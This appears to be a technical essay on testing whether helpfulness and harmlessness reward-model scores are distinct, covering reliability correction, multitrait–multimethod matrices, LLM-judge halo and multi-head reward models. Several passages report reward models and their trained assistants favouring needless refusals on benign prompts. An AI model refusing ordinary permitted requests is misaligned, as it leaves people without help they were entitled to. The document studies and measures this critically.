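The estimate of ρ_K is 1 − MSW/MSB, where MSW (the mean square within responses) measures how much the K scores of one response differ, and MSB (the mean square between responses) measures how much the responses' average scores differ. With only two retrained models, the correlation between their centred scores is a simple estimate of ρ₁. The scores must be centred because otherwise two models whose scores agree across prompts could look reliable even if their scores disagreed across responses to the same prompt.

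The Spearman–Brown formula also applies to human ratings. In *Poolwise*, the average of three annotators' helpfulness ratings had a reliability of 0.73 on a large set of training prompts. Solving the formula for ρ₁ gives a reliability of about 0.47 for one annotator. Reaching 0.85 would take seven annotators per response.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their reward models with the same settings, the new versions put 81% to 85% of response pairs in the same order as the originals. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.89 between the original and retrained models' scores. These models were trained to score helpfulness, and harmlessness scores may be less stable.

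The reliability estimate also depends on what the tester changes between runs. If only the seed for reward training changes, every run inherits the same quirks from the pretrained network, and those quirks count as reliable. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models for summaries disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs, and that disagreement increased as an assistant trained on the scores. So reliability measured with one pretrained network is probably too high for comparisons across networks, and reliability measured on ordinary responses may not hold for responses from a heavily trained assistant.

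Another option is to train each model on a different half of the comparisons. This also captures variation in the annotators' choices, but a model trained on half the data is usually noisier than the full model, so the reliability estimate is likely to be too low. The Spearman–Brown formula can't correct this because it describes the effect of averaging more scores, not of training on more data.

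### Correcting for unreliability

If the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other, it adds nothing to their covariance on average. It does increase the variances. A score with reliability ρ has a variance 1/ρ times as large as it would have without noise, so the observed correlation equals the noise-free correlation multiplied by √(ρ_h × ρ_s), where ρ_h and ρ_s are the reliabilities of the two scores. Dividing by the same quantity undoes the shrinkage:

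corrected r = observed r / √(ρ_h × ρ_s).

Suppose the observed correlation is −0.55, and the reliabilities are 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness. To correct for measurement error, we divide −0.55 by the square root of 0.70 × 0.65, which gives about −0.82, a strong correlation rather than a moderate one.

Whether a correlation of −0.82 indicates poor discriminant validity depends on the prompts. If two thirds of them are harmful, a perfect pair of scores would also have a correlation of −√0.67 ≈ −0.82. If all the prompts are benign, −0.82 means that helpfulness and harmlessness are nearly the same score with the sign reversed.

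The assumption of independent noise often fails for scores from the same training run. Li and Ni studied two scores for how hard an image is for a classifier to learn, one based on the size of its early errors and the other on how much its predictions fluctuated. Within a run, the errors in the two scores had a correlation of +0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Two reward heads on one network have the same problem. If their noise is positively correlated, a similar shift would make a strongly negative correlation look weaker than it is. Taking the helpfulness score from one run and the harmlessness score from another avoids the problem. When Li and Ni took their two image scores from separate runs, using 50,000 images, the correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

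The correction can also produce impossible values when the reliabilities are low, because an estimated reliability can be close to zero by chance, and dividing by it makes the result very large. Li and Ni applied the correction within each of 100 classes of images, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni proved that the expected squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs.

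Their remedy is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and to divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction smaller. Otherwise, the tester reports the uncorrected correlation and labels it as uncorrected. In simulations with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time.

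On benign prompts, a good harmlessness score should often fail the significance test. If no response does any harm, the responses don't differ in harmlessness, so retrained models' rankings of them should differ at random. A reliability of 0.7 on benign prompts would mean that the models' scores consistently track something, which might be real harm from bad answers, such as wrong advice about combining painkillers, or might be refusal.

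### Intervals

The estimated correlation is imprecise when there are few prompts. With two responses per prompt and a true correlation near zero, its 95% interval is roughly ±2/√N for N prompts, which is ±0.28 for 50 prompts and ±0.10 for 400.

The interval usually comes from a bootstrap. The tester randomly draws as many prompts as the original set has, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt, and recalculates the correlation. After a couple of thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing single responses instead would make the interval too narrow, because when a prompt has two responses, their centred scores differ only in sign and provide only one independent observation. For models trained with several seeds, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew both prompts and seeds in each of 2,000 repetitions, so that their intervals also covered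 variation from training.

An interval for the corrected correlation is even wider, because the reliabilities are uncertain too. In Li and Ni's simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, one standard kind of interval had an average width of about 1.9, compared with 2 for the full range of possible correlations. A correlation that doesn't differ significantly from zero is not evidence that the scores are distinct. For example, an interval from −0.7 to 0.1 on benign prompts includes zero, but it also includes correlations negative enough to be a severe failure of discriminant validity.

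### A matrix with two methods

Even a precise, corrected correlation of −0.82 could reflect either a real conflict between the qualities on these prompts or a bias the reward models share. Distinguishing the two requires measuring both qualities with a second method. Campbell and Fiske put the correlations between all the measures in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix.

The matrix below uses reward models and human ratings as the methods. The reward-model figures continue the example above, and the other numbers are invented. The scores are centred and cover both harmful and benign prompts. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

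| | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Helpfulness, people | Harmlessness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, reward model | (0.70) | | | |
| Harmlessness, reward model | −0.55 | (0.65) | | |
| Helpfulness, people | 0.50 | −0.30 | (0.75) | |
| Harmlessness, people | −0.28 | 0.45 | −0.25 | (0.72) |

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare the sizes of these correlations. The comparison here ignores the signs of correlations between different qualities.

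| Criterion | Numbers in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of the same quality correlate clearly | 0.50 and 0.45 | met |
| They correlate more than different qualities measured by different methods | 0.50 and 0.45 against 0.30 and 0.28 | met |
| They correlate more than different qualities measured by the same method | 0.50 and 0.45 against 0.25 for people and 0.55 for reward models | met for people only |
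| The qualities have the same pattern of relations under every method | all four correlations between different qualities are negative | met, but nearly uninformative with two qualities |

Each reward model's scores correlate moderately with human ratings of the quality it should measure, which is convergent validity, but the two models' scores correlate more strongly with each other than with those ratings. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations with human ratings to 0.69 for helpfulness and 0.66 for harmlessness, still below the correlation of 0.82 between the two models' scores.

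The human ratings also give an idea of how the two qualities should correlate on these prompts. After correction, the correlation is −0.34 for the human ratings and −0.82 for the reward models. The qualities do conflict somewhat, but most of the reward models' negative correlation seems to come from the models themselves. Refusal is an obvious possible cause, though the matrix alone can't confirm it.

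The *heterotrait–monotrait ratio* summarises the matrix in one number. It divides the average correlation between measures of different constructs by the geometric mean of the correlations between measures of the same construct. Using absolute values, the numerator is (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.25)/4 = 0.345 and the denominator is √(0.50 × 0.45), or about 0.474, so the ratio is 0.73. Absolute values are essential here because the signed ratio would be −0.73, and even two exactly opposite scores would pass a test that only required the ratio to be below some positive cutoff.

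Researchers often take a ratio below 0.85 as evidence of discriminant validity, and some prefer 0.70 for correlations. The example passes the 0.85 cutoff but fails the 0.70 one. The low correlation between the human ratings brings down the average used in the ratio, which partly hides the problem with the reward models. If the tester leaves out the two same-method correlations, the ratio falls to 0.61 and passes both cutoffs, but one of those correlations is the number that revealed the problem. The ratio is a reasonable summary, but it does not replace reading the matrix.

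Both cutoffs are conventions, and two measures that correlate at 0.85 still share 72% of their variance. A fixed cutoff is especially arbitrary for helpfulness and harmlessness because the expected correlation depends on the prompts. By the formula −√p, two perfect scores would pass a cutoff of 0.70 when 48% of the prompts are harmful and fail when 50% are. It makes more sense to compare the reward models' correlation with the correlation between human scores on the same prompts.

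As of December 2026, there appears to be no published matrix of this kind for helpfulness and harmlessness reward scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 AI benchmarks, but it correlates rankings of AI models, so its results don't show how a reward model scores two responses. Bai and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as "anti-correlated objectives", but they infer this from how badly models trained on one kind of comparison do on the other, and they don't report a correlation between scores. Tanwar and Atanasova come closest, with separate models for each quality and three seeds for each. Their main results are accuracies, but models like theirs would be enough to fill in the reward-model part of the matrix, including the reliabilities, although researchers would still have to collect the human ratings.

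### Language models as the second method

A language model's ratings of each response for helpfulness and harmlessness can serve as the second method, and they cost less than human ratings. But a language-model judge is a less independent check than a person, because reward models are also built from language models and may share the judge's biases.

To guard against this, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, the 2026 study of personality scores in 25 language models, used human ratings of 300 of the 2,500 responses as its main standard and did not let judges rate models from their own provider. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one family provide much less information than five independent judges would. For the matrix, the judge should come from a different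 family than the network underneath the reward models.

LLM judges may also be worse at rating harmlessness than helpfulness. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), judges agreed with human ratings less on safety and empathy than on guidance and informativeness. A low correlation between a harmlessness reward model and a judge's safety ratings could then come from errors in the judge's ratings.

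A high correlation can be misleading too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors given only the surface form of responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Two methods might therefore agree because both respond to the same surface features. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and change when a small edit alters that quality. For the councillor prompts, one test could reword a refusal, and another could replace the office address with the home address.

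Judges also have trouble distinguishing different qualities. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge responses to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. They also calculated heterotrait–monotrait ratios from absolute correlations, using a threshold of 0.85. Few ordinary queries raise serious safety questions, and some judges often gave no usable safety rating, so the results don't show that judges would confuse helpfulness and harmlessness on harmful prompts. But they are a reason to check the correlation between a judge's own two ratings before using either as a standard. Language models that answer questionnaires show a similar problem. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an average of 67% of subscale pairs exceeded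 the 0.85 threshold across 37 models.

A rater's overall impression can make their judgements of different traits more similar, an effect psychologists call *halo*. For example, a judge with a good overall impression of a response may rate it as both helpful and harmless. Halo raises the correlation between the two ratings, so it could cancel out the negative correlation that arises when judges rate refusals as harmless but unhelpful.

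*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most careful study of halo in language-model judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese exam essays on five skills, three times each. Good writers tend to do well on every skill, so a plain correlation between the marks would exaggerate halo. Sunkavalli instead fitted a model of essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation was .264, and individual judges ranged from .15 to .49. The pooled correlation for trained human raters was .148.

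This looked like more halo in the judges, and it just cleared the planned margin of .10. But the human figure came from a different test, with English essays and other traits. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark those English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and calibrated judges and humans together in one model for each set of essays. The comparison reversed, with the judges' median at .19 on one set and .37 on the other, while the two human raters had .36 and .47 on the first and .53 and .59 on the second. The same human raters had ranged from .00 to .26 when calibrated alone, compared with .36 to .59 when calibrated with the judges.

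Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges show more halo than people. The second comparison is fairer because everyone marked the same essays, but it was not part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the first might not have prompted another. For a helpfulness–harmlessness matrix, halo figures for people and judges are comparable only if both groups rate the same responses on the same scales and go through the same calibration.

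The study also tested asking for each skill in a separate call. In a follow-up with 125 essays and six of the cheaper judges, this reduced the median halo from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Nobody seems to have tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness, but it is easy to ask for the two ratings in separate calls and name only one quality in each.

Asking the same judge repeatedly is less useful. Sunkavalli's judges reached a consistency of .80 with only one or two calls, but on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from a trained rater's marks than a second trained rater was. Repeated calls don't remove halo either, because the same overall impression can affect every call. Correcting for unreliability using repeated calls therefore removes only the random part of the error. If a judge gave each response the same biased rating on every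 call, its reliability would be 1 and the correction would change nothing.

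## Comparing the heads of a multi-attribute reward model

Some reward models have a separate head for each of several qualities, so a tester can correlate a helpfulness score with a safety score without training anything new. A correlation can come from related qualities, related training labels or, because the heads share internal features, one strong feature that affects both scores.

### How ArmoRM combines its heads

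ArmoRM is a well-documented example. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added 19 linear heads to an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they kept fixed. Each head computes its own weighted sum of the network's features, the numbers that make up its internal state at the last token. The 19 labels include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and come from eight datasets, so two heads may have learned from different prompts and different raters.

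The heads learn from absolute ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, by minimising the squared error of their predictions. Ratings show how much better one response is than another. Comparisons lose this information, since responses rated 1 and 5 would produce the same comparison as responses rated 2 and 3. Ratings also fix the additive constant in the scores, which comparisons leave arbitrary, although testers should still centre the scores within each prompt.

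A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and gives each head a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. On a request for a councillor's home address, the gate might give the safety head 0.7 and the helpfulness head 0.3, and on a request for the office address 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted sum would mostly reflect safety on the first prompt and helpfulness on the second, so a validity test needs each head's score before weighting. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. That result is for the combined score, so it doesn't show whether the heads are distinct.

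### Subtracting the verbosity score

Most of ArmoRM's heads correlated strongly with its verbosity head. The gate can't cancel this with a negative weight, so the developers replaced each score rᵢ with

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose,

and chose λᵢ separately for each head so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with the verbosity score. With an ordinary Pearson correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. ArmoRM uses Spearman's rank correlation instead, calculated on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses.

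After the adjustment, responses with higher verbosity scores no longer tend to rank higher on the other heads across UltraFeedback as a whole. But an overall correlation of zero can result from a positive correlation on benign prompts and a negative one on harmful prompts. The correlation may also return on other data. In addition, the verbosity score is only a prediction of how verbose a rater would find the response.

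Nor does the adjustment make the other heads distinct from one another. Suppose the helpfulness and safety scores correlate at r_hs, and each correlates with verbosity, at r_hv and r_sv. After the Pearson version of the subtraction, their correlation is

(r_hs − r_hv r_sv) / √((1 − r_hv²)(1 − r_sv²)).

If the helpfulness and harmlessness scores each correlate 0.6 with verbosity and 0.5 with each other, subtracting the part of each score that verbosity predicts reduces their correlation to 0.22. If the two scores are initially uncorrelated with each other, the same adjustment changes their correlation to −0.56, because their shared correlation with verbosity had offset a negative relation between the remaining parts. A tester should therefore report the correlation both before and after the adjustment.

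Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why zero dependence on a feature in the reference data is limited evidence. When developers subtract a feature's contribution from the score, the dependence is zero by construction on the data used for the calculation, but generally not on the responses that an assistant produces after training on the adjusted score. In an experiment with a direct penalty on length, a small language model gave shorter responses but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

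### Why orthogonal weights are not enough

Developers can also try to separate heads during training. *ODIN* (2024) trains one head for quality and one for length. One additional loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and another pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards being orthogonal (at right angles). Orthogonal weight vectors usually still give correlated scores.

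Write f for the features of a response, μ for their average over all responses, and Σ for their covariance matrix, E[(f − μ)(f − μ)ᵀ]. Head i gives the score wᵢᵀf plus a constant, so its deviation from its average is wᵢᵀ(f − μ). The covariance of two heads is the average product of their deviations:

Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) = E[wᵢᵀ(f − μ)(f − μ)ᵀwⱼ] = wᵢᵀΣwⱼ.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8. A helpfulness head with weights (1, 0) outputs the first feature, and a safety head with weights (0, 1) outputs the second. The weight vectors are orthogonal, since 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, but the scores correlate at 0.8 because the features do. Changing the safety head's weights to (−0.8, 1) makes the scores uncorrelated, although the weight vectors are no longer orthogonal.

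Even with thousands of features, a small weight on one highly variable feature can be enough to strongly correlate the scores of two heads with orthogonal weights. For example, suppose the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, except for a refusal feature with variance 51. Two heads have orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, with weights on refusal of −0.3 for helpfulness and +0.3 for safety. The refusal feature contributes 51 × (−0.3) × 0.3 = −4.59 to the covariance of the scores, and the other features contribute +0.09, for a total of −4.5. Each score has a variance of 5.5, so the correlation is −0.82. The feature covariance matrix Σ depends on the responses, so the same heads' scores would be uncorrelated on responses where the refusal feature had variance 1.

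Orthogonal weights give uncorrelated scores if they are principal components of the features, because the feature covariance Σ has no cross terms between those directions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) builds reward heads from such components and then describes each attribute by how much weight it puts on each head. Attributes built from these uncorrelated heads can still be closely related. The weights for storytelling correlate about 0.87 with those for humour, while the weights for scientific rigour correlate −0.46 with those for chat.

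### Correlated ratings and correlated heads

If two heads correlate, the labels they were trained on may have correlated too. The clearest published figures come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table compares these ratings with those in the older HelpSteer dataset. The last column gives agreement between annotators as a weighted kappa, which was 0.79 for helpfulness.

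| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

These are correlations between people's ratings, not between heads. Correctness and helpfulness are almost the same rating. If we take kappa as the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three, and correcting the 0.94 correlation for unreliability gives a value slightly above 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and this result probably arises because the same people gave both ratings, so their errors were related. Halo may contribute, but a high raw correlation isn't enough to show it, as Sunkavalli notes of essay marks.

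The ratings also show how much the correlation between two attributes depends on the responses being rated. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2, probably because better language models wrote the responses and nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4.

Heads can correlate more strongly than their labels without anything being wrong. Suppose developers fit two heads by least squares to ratings of the same responses. Each rating is then the head's score plus an error that is uncorrelated with all the features, so

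Cov(ratings) = Cov(scores) + Cov(errors).

Suppose the ratings have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, and each head explains 60% of the variance in its rating. If the heads' errors are unrelated, the scores have a covariance of 0.5 and variances of 0.6, so they correlate at 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. This is higher than the correlation between the ratings because the scores leave out noise that weakened it. If the errors instead have a covariance of 0.2, the scores correlate at only 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50. A tester who finds a correlation of 0.83 between heads needs to examine the ratings and the heads' errors before attributing it to the network.

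HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness rating, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published correlation between the outputs of a safety head and a helpfulness head. The closest work is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which compares reward models' internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These cosines don't determine the correlation between scores. The range was similar, 0.534 to 0.917, in a reward model with only one head, so the ArmoRM range is weak evidence about what separate heads add.

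There is some indirect evidence that a helpfulness head can also judge safety. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench (93.0 against 92.4) and ranked 94.6% of the safety pairs correctly, despite having no safety labels. The underlying language model had already had safety training, and annotators may have rated good refusals as helpful. Whatever the reason, high accuracy on safety pairs is not evidence that a safety head measures something a helpfulness head misses.

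### Ten safety rules on the same responses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, avoided one problem with ArmoRM's labels by having a language model rate every response from 0 to 1 on every attribute. Their attributes were ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. The responses came from about 70,000 pairs in the Anthropic data and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

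The main finding is that rules with higher entropy, meaning their ratings were spread more widely over the possible values, tended to pick the response people preferred less often. The correlation across the ten rules was −0.93. The paper's method, ENCORE, trains one head for each rule and gives less weight to rules with high entropy. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly on XSTest, where some prompts call for a refusal and others only look unsafe. The models in the first four rows use the same starting network.

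| Model | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| One head, trained on comparisons | 100 | 60.0 |
| One rule at a time, average of random choices | 98.4 | 53.6 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 98.0 | 70.4 |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 98.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 89.6 | 95.6 |

Combining ten rules helped on benign prompts, but ENCORE still scored the wrong response higher on more than a quarter of them. This may be partly because none of the rules penalises a needless refusal, and a polite refusal satisfies most of them. All ten heads could therefore reward refusing, despite their different names.

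Li and colleagues don't report correlations between the rules, so their results don't show whether the heads are distinct. A rule's accuracy at predicting people's overall choice can't show this either, because a rule scores well on that measure by resembling the overall choice. The rule with notably high entropy was that a response should condemn violence, which is hard to apply to conversations about other topics. Giving it less weight may improve the combined score, but it also reduces the influence of the only head devoted to violence.

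### Probing for six attributes

A reward model may contain information about an attribute even if it has no head for it. To test for this, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze existing reward models and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has an easier version with two labels per attribute, and the table gives accuracies from that version. The two baselines are also reward models, trained on open-source preference data.

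| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a baseline | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| RM-Gemma-2B, a reward model | 54.5% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, a baseline | 68.7% | 60.1% |

The paper concludes that reward models have difficulty capturing all six attributes at once. RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM-13B, a much larger and unrelated model, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, but five of them are listed under different attributes. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers for both models always gave the most common label, and that one row of results has its columns in the wrong order. If so, the results don't show that RM-Gemma-2B has information about helpfulness and almost none about harmlessness, as they seem to. A classifier would get 71.7% on helpfulness without learning anything, and none of the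 other models in the main comparison did better.

Harmlessness is also hard to compare with the other attributes in this design because its examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest come from HelpSteer. As with the two halves of the Anthropic data, the attribute being scored and the source of the prompts change together. Even with shared examples, two accurate classifiers could both rely on the same feature, such as refusal.

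MRMBench also has some evidence of convergent validity. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data, used each to train an assistant, and compared probe accuracy with the assistant's performance. The correlation was above 0.8 for every attribute. But if more data improves everything, helpfulness accuracy might predict an assistant's harmlessness as well as harmlessness accuracy does, so these correlations aren't evidence of discriminant validity.

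### When developers want correlated heads

A positive correlation between heads makes discriminant validity harder to show, but it can help in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a preference head on ordinary comparisons and attribute heads on ratings, all on a shared network. They wanted the comparisons to improve the attribute heads because comparisons are plentiful and good attribute ratings are scarce.

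Under the theorem, once training has converged, the average attribute score is at least c times the preference score minus a constant, where c is nonnegative. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average attribute score, even if developers use only the preference head. The proof assumes that, on average, the attribute scores add up to at least as much for chosen responses as for rejected ones. This assumption still holds if, for example, chosen responses score 0.9 higher on helpfulness but 0.3 lower on harmlessness, so a high preference score guarantees nothing about harmlessness alone.

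With a 7-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training raised the attribute heads' average score on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9, and their accuracy on its safety pairs from 54.3% to 83.6%. None of the five HelpSteer2 attributes is safety, so the safety improvement must have come from the comparisons. This improvement makes the heads' average more useful as a reward, but it also suggests that the heads moved towards a general preference score. *Pragma-VL* (2026) uses similar reasoning to train helpfulness and safety heads jointly for models that handle both images and text.

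*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that correlate with others. It multiplies each reward's weight by 1 / (1 + the sum of its absolute correlations with the other rewards). This makes sense for two formatting checks that measure the same thing. But perfectly accurate helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate −0.71 when half the prompts are harmful, so the formula would multiply both weights by 0.58 even though the scores conflict and are not redundant.

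### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A stricter test uses pairs of responses that differ on one rated attribute and are close on all the others. If the heads are distinct, the head for that attribute should predict the higher-rated response more accurately than any other head does.

If the user asks for the councillor's office address, one pair might contain an answer with the current address and one with an out-of-date address, so that only helpfulness differs. Another pair might contain two answers with the current address, one of which also mentions where the councillor's children go to school. The user didn't ask for that, so helpfulness is about equal, but harmlessness differs. Neither pair contains a refusal, so a score that only detects refusals couldn't distinguish the answers in either pair. The table shows invented results for two distinct heads.

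| Pairs | Helpfulness head correct | Harmlessness head correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only helpfulness differs | 82% | 54% |
| Only harmlessness differs | 57% | 79% |

The mismatched head is "correct" when it gives the higher score to the response that is better on the attribute that differs. The heads should be compared within each row, because one kind of pair may be harder than the other. An accuracy far below 50%, such as 20% for the harmlessness head in the first row, is also a failure, like a strong negative correlation.

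Such pairs are hard to find in existing data when attributes are closely related. In HelpSteer2, if ratings were normally distributed and differences between responses correlated as strongly as the ratings do, only about one in a thousand pairs with equal correctness would differ by two points or more on helpfulness. Rating errors also mean that responses with equal ratings may not be equal. Suppose true differences in helpfulness and harmlessness both have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, and the rated differences have a reliability of two thirds. Pairs with a rated difference of 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness would then have an average true difference of 0.25 on harmlessness. Testers can check for this by selecting pairs using one group of annotators' ratings and having a second group re-rate them.

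The alternative is to edit responses. *RATE* (2024) defines an attribute's effect on a reward model as the expected change in score when only that attribute of the response changes. Comparing responses labelled helpful with responses labelled unhelpful doesn't measure this, because they usually differ in other ways too. Making a helpful response unhelpful may also change the score by a different amount than the reverse edit, so both are worth testing.

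*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve or worsen a response one attribute at a time and then checks the results. In one published example, all five worsened versions passed the check, but the version meant to be more concise failed. These checks should cover the attributes meant to stay the same as well as the one meant to change. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they should include whether the response avoids the question, which *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) lists as a separate attribute from both.

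Edits can also introduce changes unrelated to the intended attribute. If a head gives higher scores to the rewriting model's phrasing, it will seem to respond to whatever attribute the rewrite was meant to change. *BiasReducer* (2026) sets aside part of its model to capture the unrelated changes common to all its rewrites. A simple precaution is to have the same language model rewrite both responses in a pair, so that both have its phrasing.

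## Testing each score on the other's preference labels

Pairs of responses that differ in only one quality are hard to find, but an easier test works on ordinary preference data. It needs one set of pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the more harmless one. Both reward models score every pair in both sets, and the tester counts how often each model gives the higher score to the annotators' choice. Each model then has two accuracies, one on its own kind of label and a *cross-label* accuracy on the other kind. The tester doesn't need to centre the scores, because any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels within each pair.

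### Interpreting cross-label accuracy

The obvious benchmark is 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The table gives the usual interpretation of each result and some other explanations.

| Accuracy on the other labels | Usual interpretation | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | The score has little to do with the other quality | The model fails on unfamiliar prompts, the labels are very noisy, or opposite relations on different prompts cancel |
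| Well above 50% | The two scores overlap | The qualities coincide on these pairs, annotators judged overall quality, or the model also learned from the other labels |
| Well below 50% | Both scores depend on a common dimension, in opposite directions | The qualities really conflict on these prompts, or both scores track refusal |

An accuracy well below 50% is the hardest to explain away. Unfamiliar prompts and careless annotators push accuracy towards 50%, not past it, so something systematic must connect the score to the labels. If the differences in score and in the judged quality are roughly normally distributed and correlate at r, the accuracy is

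1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of −0.5 gives 33%, and −0.82 gives 19%.

But a low accuracy doesn't have to mean the scores are faulty. In the crossed test set, the harmful prompt asked for a councillor's home address, and five of the six possible pairs of responses differed in harmlessness. If helpfulness means serving the request as made, a perfect helpfulness score ranks all five pairs opposite to their harmlessness labels, so its accuracy is 0%. On benign prompts where no response does harm, annotators who have to choose are effectively choosing at random, so the expected accuracy is 50%. A test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of pair would give 25%, so the tester should again report harmful and benign prompts separately.

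Label errors make all four accuracies less extreme. If annotators' choices are correct with probability q and their errors are random, a model whose true accuracy is a has an expected accuracy of

0.5 + (2q − 1)(a − 0.5).

With q = 0.75, a perfect model gets only 75%, and one that is always wrong gets 25%. The factor 2q − 1 is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so it cancels when one model's margin over 50% is divided by another's. If the harmlessness model gets 70% on the harmlessness labels and the helpfulness model gets 65%, the helpfulness model has three quarters of the harmlessness model's margin, which is a lot of overlap even though 65% seems low.

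A better benchmark than 50% is available when the same pairs have both labels, as in the Safe RLHF data of Dai and colleagues. Let g be the share of pairs on which the helpfulness label and the harmlessness label favour the same response. A score that followed the helpfulness labels perfectly would have a cross-label accuracy of exactly g. If its accuracy on the helpfulness labels is a, and it is no more likely to err where the labels agree than where they differ, its expected cross-label accuracy is

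ag + (1 − a)(1 − g).

With a = 0.7 and g = 0.4, the expected accuracy is 46%. An observed accuracy of 30% would mean that the score disagrees with the harmlessness labels much more often than the annotators' helpfulness choices do.

### The 2022 mixture experiment

The best-known cross-label result comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain differences in accuracy. The underlying language models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

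Models trained on only one kind of comparison had accuracies far below chance on the other kind. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that the two objectives partly oppose each other. The two halves of their data also differ in subject, annotators and much else, but those differences alone should have lowered accuracy only to about 50%. The below-chance result is therefore evidence of a common dimension.

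The failure on helpfulness labels is more revealing than the failure on red-teaming labels. A model trained only on helpfulness should do badly on red-teaming labels, because the response that best serves a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. But most conversations in the helpfulness half are ordinary requests for help, where a perfect harmlessness score would rarely favour either response, so its accuracy should be near 50%. The harmlessness-only models instead tended to give higher scores to the responses that workers had found less helpful.

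A general preference for refusals would explain this, but so would a preference for the nonsensical or confused responses that Chehbouni and colleagues often found in the harmlessness half. A model that learned to favour such responses would fail on the helpfulness labels even if the test contained no refusals.

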